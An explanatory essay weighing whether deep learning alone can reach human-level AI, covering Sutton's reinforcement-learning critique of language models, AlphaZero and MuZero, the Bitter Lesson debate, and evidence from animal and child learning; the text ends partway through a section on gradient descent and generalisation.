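# Can deep learning alone reach human-level AI? Richard Sutton's reinforcement-learning view and the other paths

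## What "deep learning alone" and "human-level AI" mean

Deep learning is the family of methods behind most of today's well-known AI systems, from chatbots to the programs that beat the best human players at Go. These methods train neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training corrects the weights a little at a time until the outputs are right.

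Researchers disagree about whether deep learning alone can lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a person can do. Some think present systems mainly need to be larger, while others think a part is missing but disagree about which one. One of the best-known doubters is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In July 2026, Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own laboratory, Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He plans to build human-level AI there out of neural networks, which seems to conflict with his doubts about deep learning unless "deep learning alone" is defined precisely.

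### How the systems learn

A network takes in numbers (the brightness of pixels, say, or codes that stand for words), multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, passes them to the next layer and finally puts out other numbers. At the start the weights are random and the outputs worthless. The training program feeds in an example for which it has the right output, measures the error, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise the error or lower it. Gradient descent is the rule that moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

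new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A toy network with a single weight *w* turns an input *x* into the output *w* × *x*. If the right output for *x* = 2 is 6, then *w* = 1 gives an output of 2 and a squared error of 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so raising *w* reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. After more rounds, *w* settles at 3. Large networks adjust billions of weights at once in this way, and a procedure called backpropagation, or backprop, calculates all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input.

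François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a deep learning model as a big curve fitted to a large dataset. Such a curve can pass close to every point in the data and still be badly wrong elsewhere. Much of the argument about deep learning is about generalisation, which is how well learning on some cases carries over to others.

A large language model, or LLM, is a deep network first trained to predict the next piece of a text, roughly a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. The error is about 2.3 if that probability was 10%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce this error, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labeling because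 the text itself contains the right answers. Developers then train the model further to make it useful, and release it.

At that point the weights normally stop changing. A chatbot can still take account of new information from a user, because the conversation is part of its input. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with the two Oak Lab co-founders, Javed allowed for some exceptions, such as the code-completion model of the company Cursor. As he understands it, that model is updated with data pooled from many users.

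In reinforcement learning, a system acts, observes what happens, and now and then receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described this as a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues for a whole life, and intelligence as changing the actions to get more reward. Nobody gives the system examples of the right action. Suppose a chess program picks one of three moves with equal probability, plays the game out and wins. The learning rule adjusts the weights to make that move slightly more probable in similar positions. If the program had lost, the rule would have made the move slightly less probable. Over many games, luck averages out and the better moves become more probable.

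Learning only from the result at the end of a game is slow, so many reinforcement learners also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. With this estimate, a program can count capturing a piece as progress right away. Temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's main inventions, is a way to train the value function.

Sutton illustrates the missing example with a child learning to speak. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, he told Sequoia Capital, but no one can tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris", so the child has to learn by trying and listening. Javed added that if he copied the exact movements of Sutton's mouth, he would probably make a different sound.

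Pretraining gives the network the right answer at every step, while reinforcement learning gives it only a score for what it did. The score carries much less information, but it can reward an action that no human ever wrote down.

The two methods combine easily. A pretrained language model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems while a proof checker or a test program marks each attempt, and training then strengthens whatever led to correct results. A reward computed by an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. The model is still a deep network trained by gradient descent. Reinforcement learning today nearly always uses a deep network, as does AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Sutton likes to cite. Much of Sutton's dispute with the rest of the field therefore concerns what a system learns from (records of what people did, or the results of its own actions) and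 when it learns (before release, or all the time). The learning rule is also in dispute, but the disagreement is not between reinforcement learning and deep learning.

### Three readings of "deep learning alone"

People who ask whether deep learning alone will be enough may have any of these in mind:

- The present recipe, with more data and more computing power.
- Deep networks that learn by gradient descent from any mix of prediction and reinforcement, on any kind of data, including video or a robot's own movements.
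- Any neural network at all, including networks with learning rules that nobody has invented yet.

The present recipe keeps changing. Chollet recalls that in early 2023, GPT-4 looked like a scaled-up GPT-3, and many people expected human-level AI to emerge from further scaling. The recipe then was mostly pretraining. It now also includes a good deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so people who call the recipe insufficient today are not rejecting quite the same thing as people who said so in 2023.

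Sutton's answer depends on what "deep learning alone" means. He does not think enlarging the present recipe will be enough, and told Sequoia Capital that fluent use of language is something like 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He also appears to think that gradient descent on a better mix of data would fall short. He told Patel that gradient descent will find a solution to the problems a network has seen, but that where several solutions exist, nothing in the method favours the one that generalises well, and that training on something new often damages what the network knew before. Javed called this an algorithmic gap and doubted that anyone could close it by simply switching on new learning rules in an existing model, because the network would have to learn under those rules from scratch. Sutton does, however, think neural networks can reach human-level AI. He wants "continual deep learning"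 and thinks it is within reach. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* ("Turing Award winner Richard Sutton"), describes Oak Lab as an attempt to break with the current way of doing deep learning.

The line between ordinary gradient descent and a new learning rule isn't obvious. Sutton describes continual backprop, one of his group's algorithms, as exactly like backprop except that it keeps introducing new units with random weights into the network. Whether that still counts as gradient descent probably matters little. What a model learns from and when it learns matter more, and both can be chosen separately from the rule. A laboratory could use plain backprop to let a model learn all day from its own actions, if the forgetting proved manageable, or it could invent a new rule and still train on text. On timing, Javed was conciliatory, saying that any amount of pretraining is fine and that the big disagreement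 is over letting the model learn afterwards. Sutton was less accepting of pretraining when he spoke with Patel, and said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, makes a different distinction, between LLMs and deep learning in the wider sense. He said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that LLMs will never achieve humanlike intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Yet the approach he and his co-authors favour in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) is still deep learning. Its networks learn by prediction from unlabelled data, but they predict compact descriptions of a situation instead of words or pixels. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the same meeting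 that "one or two more breakthroughs" may be necessary. Whether deep learning alone would then be enough depends on what those breakthroughs are.

### What counts as human-level

The other phrase is just as slippery. Many researchers speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and use the term for quite different things.

Hassabis has one of the most demanding definitions of human-level AI. Kahn reports that he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. The system would have to come up with important conjectures of its own, not just prove other people's.

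*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts tests designed for people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. With that zero, a model could score at most 90%. Both models are old by now, but the zero is interesting because it is what one would expect from Sutton's complaint about fixed weights, and the test had nothing to do with him.

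Employers might prefer to ask whether an AI can replace a remote worker. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave this question out because they want to measure human-level AI, not what they call economy-level AI. The Remote Labor Index tries to answer it directly with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work according to the *Remote Labor Index* page of Epoch AI, a research group. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, as Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 464*. Epoch AI ran a similar exercise on its own staff's tasks, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average. The two results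 are closer than they look, because Epoch AI gives credit for the parts of a task that a model gets right, whereas a freelance project with one serious flaw is a failure. The models in Epoch AI's exercise were also newer.

Sutton prefers a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and that it comes in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. This definition sets no threshold at which a machine becomes human-level, but it does require the machine to have goals. Sutton told Patel that language models don't meet this requirement, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world and so is not a goal in any substantive sense.

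This is a strong objection to pretraining on its own. It is weaker against models later trained with reinforcement learning, and Sutton conceded to Patel that a system which searches for proofs has in some way been given a goal. He also proposed in a 2016 note, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. It may well be useful to treat a coding program that retries until its tests pass as having a goal.

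By July 2026 Sutton had added adaptation to his definition of intelligence. In a Shanghai speech reported by Jin (2026) in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"), he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. If adapting means changing the weights, this definition excludes any model with fixed weights, however much it can do. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same division across the field, between definitions based on what an AI can do out of the box and those based on what it can learn to do. They favour the second kind, and would measure learning by how quickly a system picks up new skills.

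*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a generous definition of human-level AI and concludes that AI already meets it. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, the essay argues that a machine need not be perfect or master every field, since no individual person meets either standard, and that the best language models already hold adequate conversations and solve doctoral-level problems in several subjects.

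These definitions lead to different verdicts on roughly one generation of models, that of 2025. Chen and colleagues count them as generally intelligent, while Hendrycks and colleagues put the best of them a little over halfway to human level. The models could do one freelance project in forty, and Sutton would say they lack what makes a system intelligent at all. If Chen and colleagues are right, deep learning has already reached human-level AI, and most of the dispute about missing parts is over. Under Hassabis's definition, that dispute is still wide open. A definition that requires learning on the job settles part of the answer by the choice of words. The more useful question is then whether a system can do everything people do without learning as it goes.

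Defenders of the current approach, such as Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, expect language models to match leading human experts soon. Sutton expects agents that learn continually from their own experience to overtake anything trained on human text. Chollet would add symbolic reasoning so that a system can assemble an explicit program for a new kind of problem. LeCun wants networks to learn, largely from video, world models that predict what will happen next if a given action is taken. Instead of searching for the right learning method, supporters of whole-brain emulation would build a computer model of a particular brain from a scan.

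## AlphaZero and the argument that general methods win

Sutton's best evidence that learning from experience can overtake human knowledge comes from games. Between the early 1990s and 2019, researchers built a series of programs that learned backgammon, Go, chess and finally video games. The later programs mostly learned with less human help, and they were much stronger than the earlier ones.

### Temporal-difference learning

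The first program in the line trained its value function with Sutton's temporal-difference learning, which doesn't wait for the end of the game. After every step, the program compares its latest prediction with the one before and corrects the earlier one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for the situation the program has just left, V(s′) is the estimate for the one it has reached, and r is any reward it received on the way. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and α (alpha) is the step size.

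Suppose a chess program values a position at 0.50, an even chance of winning. It then captures a piece and values the new position at 0.65. The game isn't over, so the reward is 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the value of the first position rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.65 − 0.50) = 0.515. In later games, the values of positions that lead to the first position will move towards 0.515 instead of 0.50, so the increase spreads back one position at a time. Sutton told Patel that the rise in the estimate also reinforces the move that caused it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, which ties the program's estimates to real outcomes and not just to one another.

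### From TD-Gammon to MuZero

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon in this way by playing against itself. Tesauro used a variant that also passes a shrinking share of each correction back to earlier positions in the same game. The dice allow several hundred continuations per turn, too many for a deep search, so the program depended on judging positions well. Playing both sides, it scored every legal move and chose the one with the highest score. At first the weights were random, and a game could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces was about as good as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade.

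TD-Gammon therefore didn't need the expert games, but Tesauro put the hand-designed features back in to improve it further. With them, the program lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991, and a later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. These results are closer to a draw than to Sutton's claim to Patel that TD-Gammon beat the world's best players.

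Go was harder than chess because a typical position offers about 250 moves, against 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good way to judge positions. A DeepMind team led by David Silver made the breakthrough with AlphaGo. Silver has since founded a company to take learning from experience beyond games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) went back to human examples. They trained a policy network, which gives every possible move a probability, to imitate the moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. They then used self-play to strengthen this network and trained a separate value network to predict who would win the self-play games.

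During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies. It judged each position it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the one that self-play had strengthened. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

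In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then removed the human games, the hand-designed features and the quick simulated games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network to produce both move probabilities and a value, and it learned from its own search.

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations. Each one went down the tree of continuations, favouring moves that had led to good positions so far or that the network thought likely, with a bonus for moves the search had rarely tried. On reaching a new position, the simulation asked the network for a value and averaged it into the scores of the moves that led there. Suppose the network gave some move a probability of only 10%, but the positions behind it kept looking good, so that 960 of the 1,600 simulations went through it. The search would then recommend the move with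 a probability of 60%, and training would push the network's 10% towards 60%. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network something better to imitate. Gradient descent reduced this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term compares the predicted result *v* with the actual result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities *p* match the search's probabilities *π*.

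AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. The team also trained the same kind of network only to predict human moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours.

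That comparison only shows that self-play beats imitation. Whether self-play does better without first learning from human games matters more for Sutton's argument. The best evidence is a match between a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, and AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. This is good evidence, but not a perfectly controlled test, because Silver and colleagues do not report that the two programs had equal training.

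AlphaGo Zero still exploited the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected, which isn't true in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped this too in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), and ran the resulting program, AlphaZero, on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with nearly identical settings. They trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the self-play games.

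| Game | Rival overtaken during training | Total training | 100-game match after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

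Stockfish and Elmo were champion chess and shogi programs built with human knowledge of the games. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero won by better choosing which positions to examine. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning, but Silver and colleagues report that it trained its value estimates on the final result of each game. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented, is therefore better described as a precursor to AlphaZero than as a part of it.

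*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero whose search did not use the game's rules. AlphaZero had used them to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of a game. MuZero learned a world model instead. One part of its network turned the board or screen into a set of numbers. Another took those numbers and an imagined action and predicted the next set, along with any reward. A third predicted good moves and the value of the position. The numbers did not have to resemble a board, as long as they supported accurate predictions.

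MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, with 12 hours of training for each. On Atari, it trained its value estimates to match the reward over the next ten steps plus its own estimate of the reward after that, which is temporal-difference learning over ten steps instead of one. Its median score across the games, measured from the level of random play, was about 20 times that of human testers.

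### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019) places the game programs in a longer history. It argues that general methods that exploit computation have ultimately been the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period somewhat longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others.

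Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to program systems to look for edges or certain basic shapes, but deep networks have replaced those methods.

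Sutton argues that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, he says, it stops helping and even holds back progress, and the breakthrough finally comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning.

This is a claim about which methods gained most from growing computing power, not a proof that built-in knowledge must fail. Sutton writes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they compete for researchers' time. In 2025 he told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. But the essay also gives advice that goes beyond this observation. Sutton argues that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered,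 because the world is endlessly complicated.

His examples don't all support that advice equally well. The 1997 chess program searched on a huge scale but judged positions with a formula written by hand. The winning speech systems learned from large collections of recorded data, not from their own trial and error. Across these cases, search and learning beat hand-written knowledge. The evidence that a system performs better without human examples comes mainly from AlphaGo Zero and its successors, which is partly why people disagree about whether language models are an instance of the bitter lesson.

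### Brooks's reply

Within a week the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. The deep networks that succeeded in vision are convolutional, meaning that their designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from scratch would multiply the computation needed for training many times over. People also design the rest of the network and the training procedure, and they collect and label the data. When designers leave something out, the system can make mistakes. Brooks's example is a vision network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to recover an object's true colour from the pixels.

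The Go research partly supports Brooks. Silver and colleagues compared network designs on a fixed set of games and found that replacing the older AlphaGo's type of network with a newer one raised playing strength by more than 600 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A player with that advantage wins about 97% of the time. Merging the two networks into one added roughly another 600 points. Sutton could fairly reply that neither change contains any knowledge of Go, and that the newer design came from image recognition. His essay mentions convolution as one of the few things that modern vision networks keep. Both can be right, because Sutton is counting knowledge about the subject and Brooks is counting all the human work.

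Brooks would rather judge methods by all the resources they use, including data and electricity. People can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from enormous data sets, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, while a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500. AlphaZero also needed far more practice than a person could get. It played 44 million games of chess in training, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. Brooks also expected the slowing of Moore's law, the long trend of ever more powerful chips, to make Sutton's approach impractical. That has not happened so far because companies have bought far more chips, but this does not reduce the resources the approach requires.

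### How far games resemble the world

A different objection is that board games are unusually well suited to this sort of learning. The rules are exact and a computer can simulate them perfectly, so a program can play millions of games quickly and without risk. It can also search ahead to see what would follow from a move before making it. AlphaGo Zero depended heavily on this search. Without it, the network rated 3,055 Elo points, a little below the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, while the full program rated 5,185. Schrittwieser and colleagues themselves say that the need for known rules or an accurate simulator had kept such planning out of robotics and industrial control.

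MuZero removes part of this objection, because its search no longer needs the rules. But it still learned its model by playing an enormous number of games in a simulator. Even the version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames per Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play. The learned model was also less useful in messier environments. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for a hundred times longer than in training, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move.

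Games also have a winner or a score, which few situations in life do. Even in a game, the score can give little guidance. MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points, while the human testers averaged 4,753. A value function can spread the credit for a reward over the steps that led to it, but only after the program has found some reward.

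The philosopher Toby Ord raised a further problem, which Patel put to Sutton. DeepMind trained each MuZero network on one game, so MuZero was a general method for producing specialized agents. Perhaps reinforcement learning can only learn one thing at a time, because a reward carries so little information. Sutton answered that the designers had never tried to make one agent for all the games, and that the idea itself has no such limit. In his view, a person lives in a single world, and chess and Atari are different states the person encounters in it rather than separate worlds.

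Treating the games as states of one world is a reasonable answer to the charge that reinforcement learning is narrow in principle, and an agent can learn from more than reward, since MuZero's successors could learn from everything they observe. But an agent in such a world would still have to use what it learned in some states to do better in others, and to remember how to play chess while it learns Atari. Sutton told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". AlphaZero doesn't support his case here, because its chess network only had to learn chess.

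## Sutton's case that language models are a dead end, and the replies

AlphaZero did better without human games, but that result at Go doesn't settle whether learning from human text is a mistake. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that it is. Patel published the interview under a headline saying that Sutton thinks language models are a dead end. Patel defended the view, common among people who build these models, that they are a good foundation for adding learning from experience.

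The weak version of Sutton's claim, which Patel agrees with, is that language models need to learn from experience as well as from text. The strong version is that language models are the wrong starting point, so an agent that learns from experience from the beginning will overtake anything built on a language model. Sutton's reasons are largely independent of each other.

### Predicting people and predicting the world

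Sutton uses "world model" to mean a model that predicts the results of actions, from simple physics to larger matters such as Patel's trip from California to Edmonton for the interview. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next. Sutton told Patel that people have models of the world, but that mimicking people is not the same as having a world model.

Acting can reveal mistakes that are easy to make by only watching. Someone who had only watched a street might notice that rain often follows when people come out with umbrellas, and conclude that umbrellas bring rain. Opening an umbrella on a dry day would show them their mistake. A network in pretraining can't run this kind of test because it learns from a fixed set of data.

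Yet writing contains a lot about consequences, including plenty of explanations of what causes rain. To predict the end of a sentence about dropping sodium into water, a network has to give a high probability to fizzing or an explosion, and gradient descent corrects it if it doesn't. Patel argued that a network could hardly imitate trillions of pieces of text without building a model of the world they describe. A few days later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he wrote that refusing to call this a world model means defining the term by how a system got its knowledge, when what matters is what it can do with that knowledge.

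Sutton answered that surprise does not change a language model. The model can give a sensible reply when asked what a user will say next, but it does not change if the user says something else. This is true of a released model with fixed weights, but not of pretraining, where the error is a measure of surprise and every surprise changes the weights. Patel pointed out that even a released model can abandon a failing approach to a mathematics problem and try another. That adjustment lasts only as long as the text remains in the model's input.

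Language models can predict a good deal of what will happen, as far as people have written it down, so the claim that they can't is too strong. But after pretraining alone, they have not tested those predictions against the results of their own actions. Patel's summary of Sutton's position includes a thought experiment about this, in which a model trained only on text from 1900 fails to come up with relativity. Many people find that outcome plausible, but it is an intuition rather than a result.

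### Goals and right answers

Patel's main proposal was to treat pretraining as a prior, a set of initial beliefs that later experience can correct. Sutton rejected this because a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth, and he said pretraining shows a model what people said without defining what it ought to say. In reinforcement learning, he argued, the right action is whatever brings the most reward, so experience can show whether a hint from a person was any good.

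This is a fair description of pretraining on its own, but developers can add the goal afterwards. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with ten options of which one is right. A network that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it will never receive a reward to learn from. If pretraining has taught it to choose correctly 80% of the time at each step, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can begin to strengthen the choices that worked. The network picked up its tendencies from text without a goal, but they now serve as hints about how to reach one, and the reward tests them.

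Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described a failed attempt at the alternative in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*. At OpenAI, he worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. They pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, hardly ever earned a reward, and learned very little for the computing power they used. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, and Karpathy concluded that the language model has to come first.

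Sutton could reply that those early agents were poor examples of learning from experience. He told Patel that an agent learns from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of this. An agent that had spent a long time learning what its clicks do would not click at random when it started looking for rewards. Karpathy's experience is good evidence that text can provide a useful start, but weaker evidence that only text can.

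In his written reflections, Patel went further, calling imitation a very short form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one word long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that word. This is less convincing, since a reward doesn't reveal the correct word, and in pretraining the network's guess doesn't affect the text that follows. But his practical argument only needs imitation to help reinforcement learning get started, even if the two are different kinds of learning.

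Sutton did not dispute that reinforcement learning on top of language models works in mathematics. He thinks mathematics is special because a computer can work out the consequences of each step, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned from experience. His argument limits how far the success might extend, but by accepting the results in mathematics he concedes that pretraining can give a system something to build on.

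### How animals and children learn

When Patel said that children begin by imitating, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He sees babies in their first six months waving their hands, moving their eyes and finding out what happens, without anyone showing them which muscles to move. In his view, psychologists have found basic processes in animals for prediction and trial-and-error learning, but none for imitation. He also says that supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct output for each example, does not happen in nature.

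In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) sides with Sutton on supervised learning. Animals watch others, he says, but nobody directly controls their movements while they learn. The closest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide a spoon. He suggests that a model would learn from examples more as people do if it saw a worked solution, attempted the problem itself and received a reward for a correct answer, which is reinforcement learning.

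The evidence on whether the youngest babies imitate, in the everyday sense of copying what someone else does, favours Sutton. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues found no convincing sign of imitation, although psychologists had long believed that newborns copy facial expressions, such as an adult sticking out their tongue. They showed 106 babies a range of gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, and checked whether the babies made a gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing something else.

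Older children readily copy even useless steps. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used it to get the reward through an opening at the front. With an opaque box, the chimpanzees copied both actions. With a transparent box, they could see that the first action did nothing and mostly left it out. The children copied both actions with both boxes.

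Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture accumulates, has explained why the children's behaviour is useful even though it looks less intelligent. Patel described Henrich's explanation to Sutton, using the example of hunting seals in the Arctic. The hunter has to find the seal, make the bait and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no one could work out the whole procedure alone. A learner who skipped every step that seemed pointless might skip a necessary one.

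Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) describe a natural test of whether people can recover lost skills by trial and error in *The Cultural Niche*. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and arrows, and their numbers declined. They were as intelligent as their parents, lived in the same place and badly needed the tools, but they did not work out how to make them again by trial and error. Decades later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the lost skills.

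Some animals also learn by imitation. Young white-crowned sparrows memorise an adult's song months before they sing it properly. *The Role of Auditory Feedback in the Control of Vocalization in the White-Crowned Sparrow* (Konishi, 1965) describes birds that were deafened after they had heard the adult song but before they had practised it. They grew up to sing abnormally. To learn its song, a sparrow needs to hear its own attempts, much as Sutton says of a child learning to speak. But it also needs an adult to copy, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that animals have no basic process of imitation.

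Sutton said he agreed with Henrich's account. He called cultural learning a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to know what lets people, unlike squirrels, build semiconductors. A contributor to the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two were talking past each other because Patel was thinking about scientists and engineers and Sutton about infants.

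Karpathy questions whether animals such as squirrels support Sutton's view. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, which it could not do if it had to learn by moving its muscles at random. Evolution has already provided much of this ability, and a lot of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing. He describes the result as a kind of ghost rather than an animal, a statistical imitation of what people have written, and says further training might make it more animal-like.

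Patel raised a weakness in the comparison between pretraining and evolution when he interviewed Karpathy. Human DNA is much too small to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution must mostly have supplied a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy accepted much of this but replied that pretraining supplies both. While the network absorbs facts, it also develops procedures for solving problems and for picking up patterns from whatever text it is given. He thinks the facts may hold the network back, and would like to remove many of them and keep the procedures. Sutton would presumably like that idea, although the network would still need the text to develop those procedures.

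Animals show that a learner with the right learning process can do without text, though evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that process. Their example isn't evidence that text would harm a learner.

### Gradient descent and generalisation

Patel offered language models as a counterexample to Sutton's complaint that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that generalise well. The models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which call for many different techniques. Sutton replied that nobody knows what was in such a model's training data, and that if only one solution fits all the examples, finding it doesn't count as generalising. Patel then mentioned programming, where many designs will meet a specification and models were getting better at choosing ones that developers like. Sutton answered that people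 had brought this about by adjusting the systems until they generalised well.

Karpathy wrote that he did not follow this part of the interview. A small example makes it easier to see what is right and wrong in Sutton's complaint. Take a network with two weights whose output is

w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

and a single training example in which both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, including 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 100 and −98. On a new case with inputs 1 and 0, these three solutions give 1, 2 and 100. If both weights start at 0, the slope of the error is always the same for both, so gradient descent raises them together and stops at 1 and 1. It will never arrive at 100 and −98.

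Gradient descent is therefore biased toward certain solutions. In this simple kind of network, it finds the one closest to where it started. Whether that solution is good depends on the problem. If the second input is irrelevant and the true answer is 2 × x₁, the correct weights are 2 and 0, and gradient descent doesn't find them.

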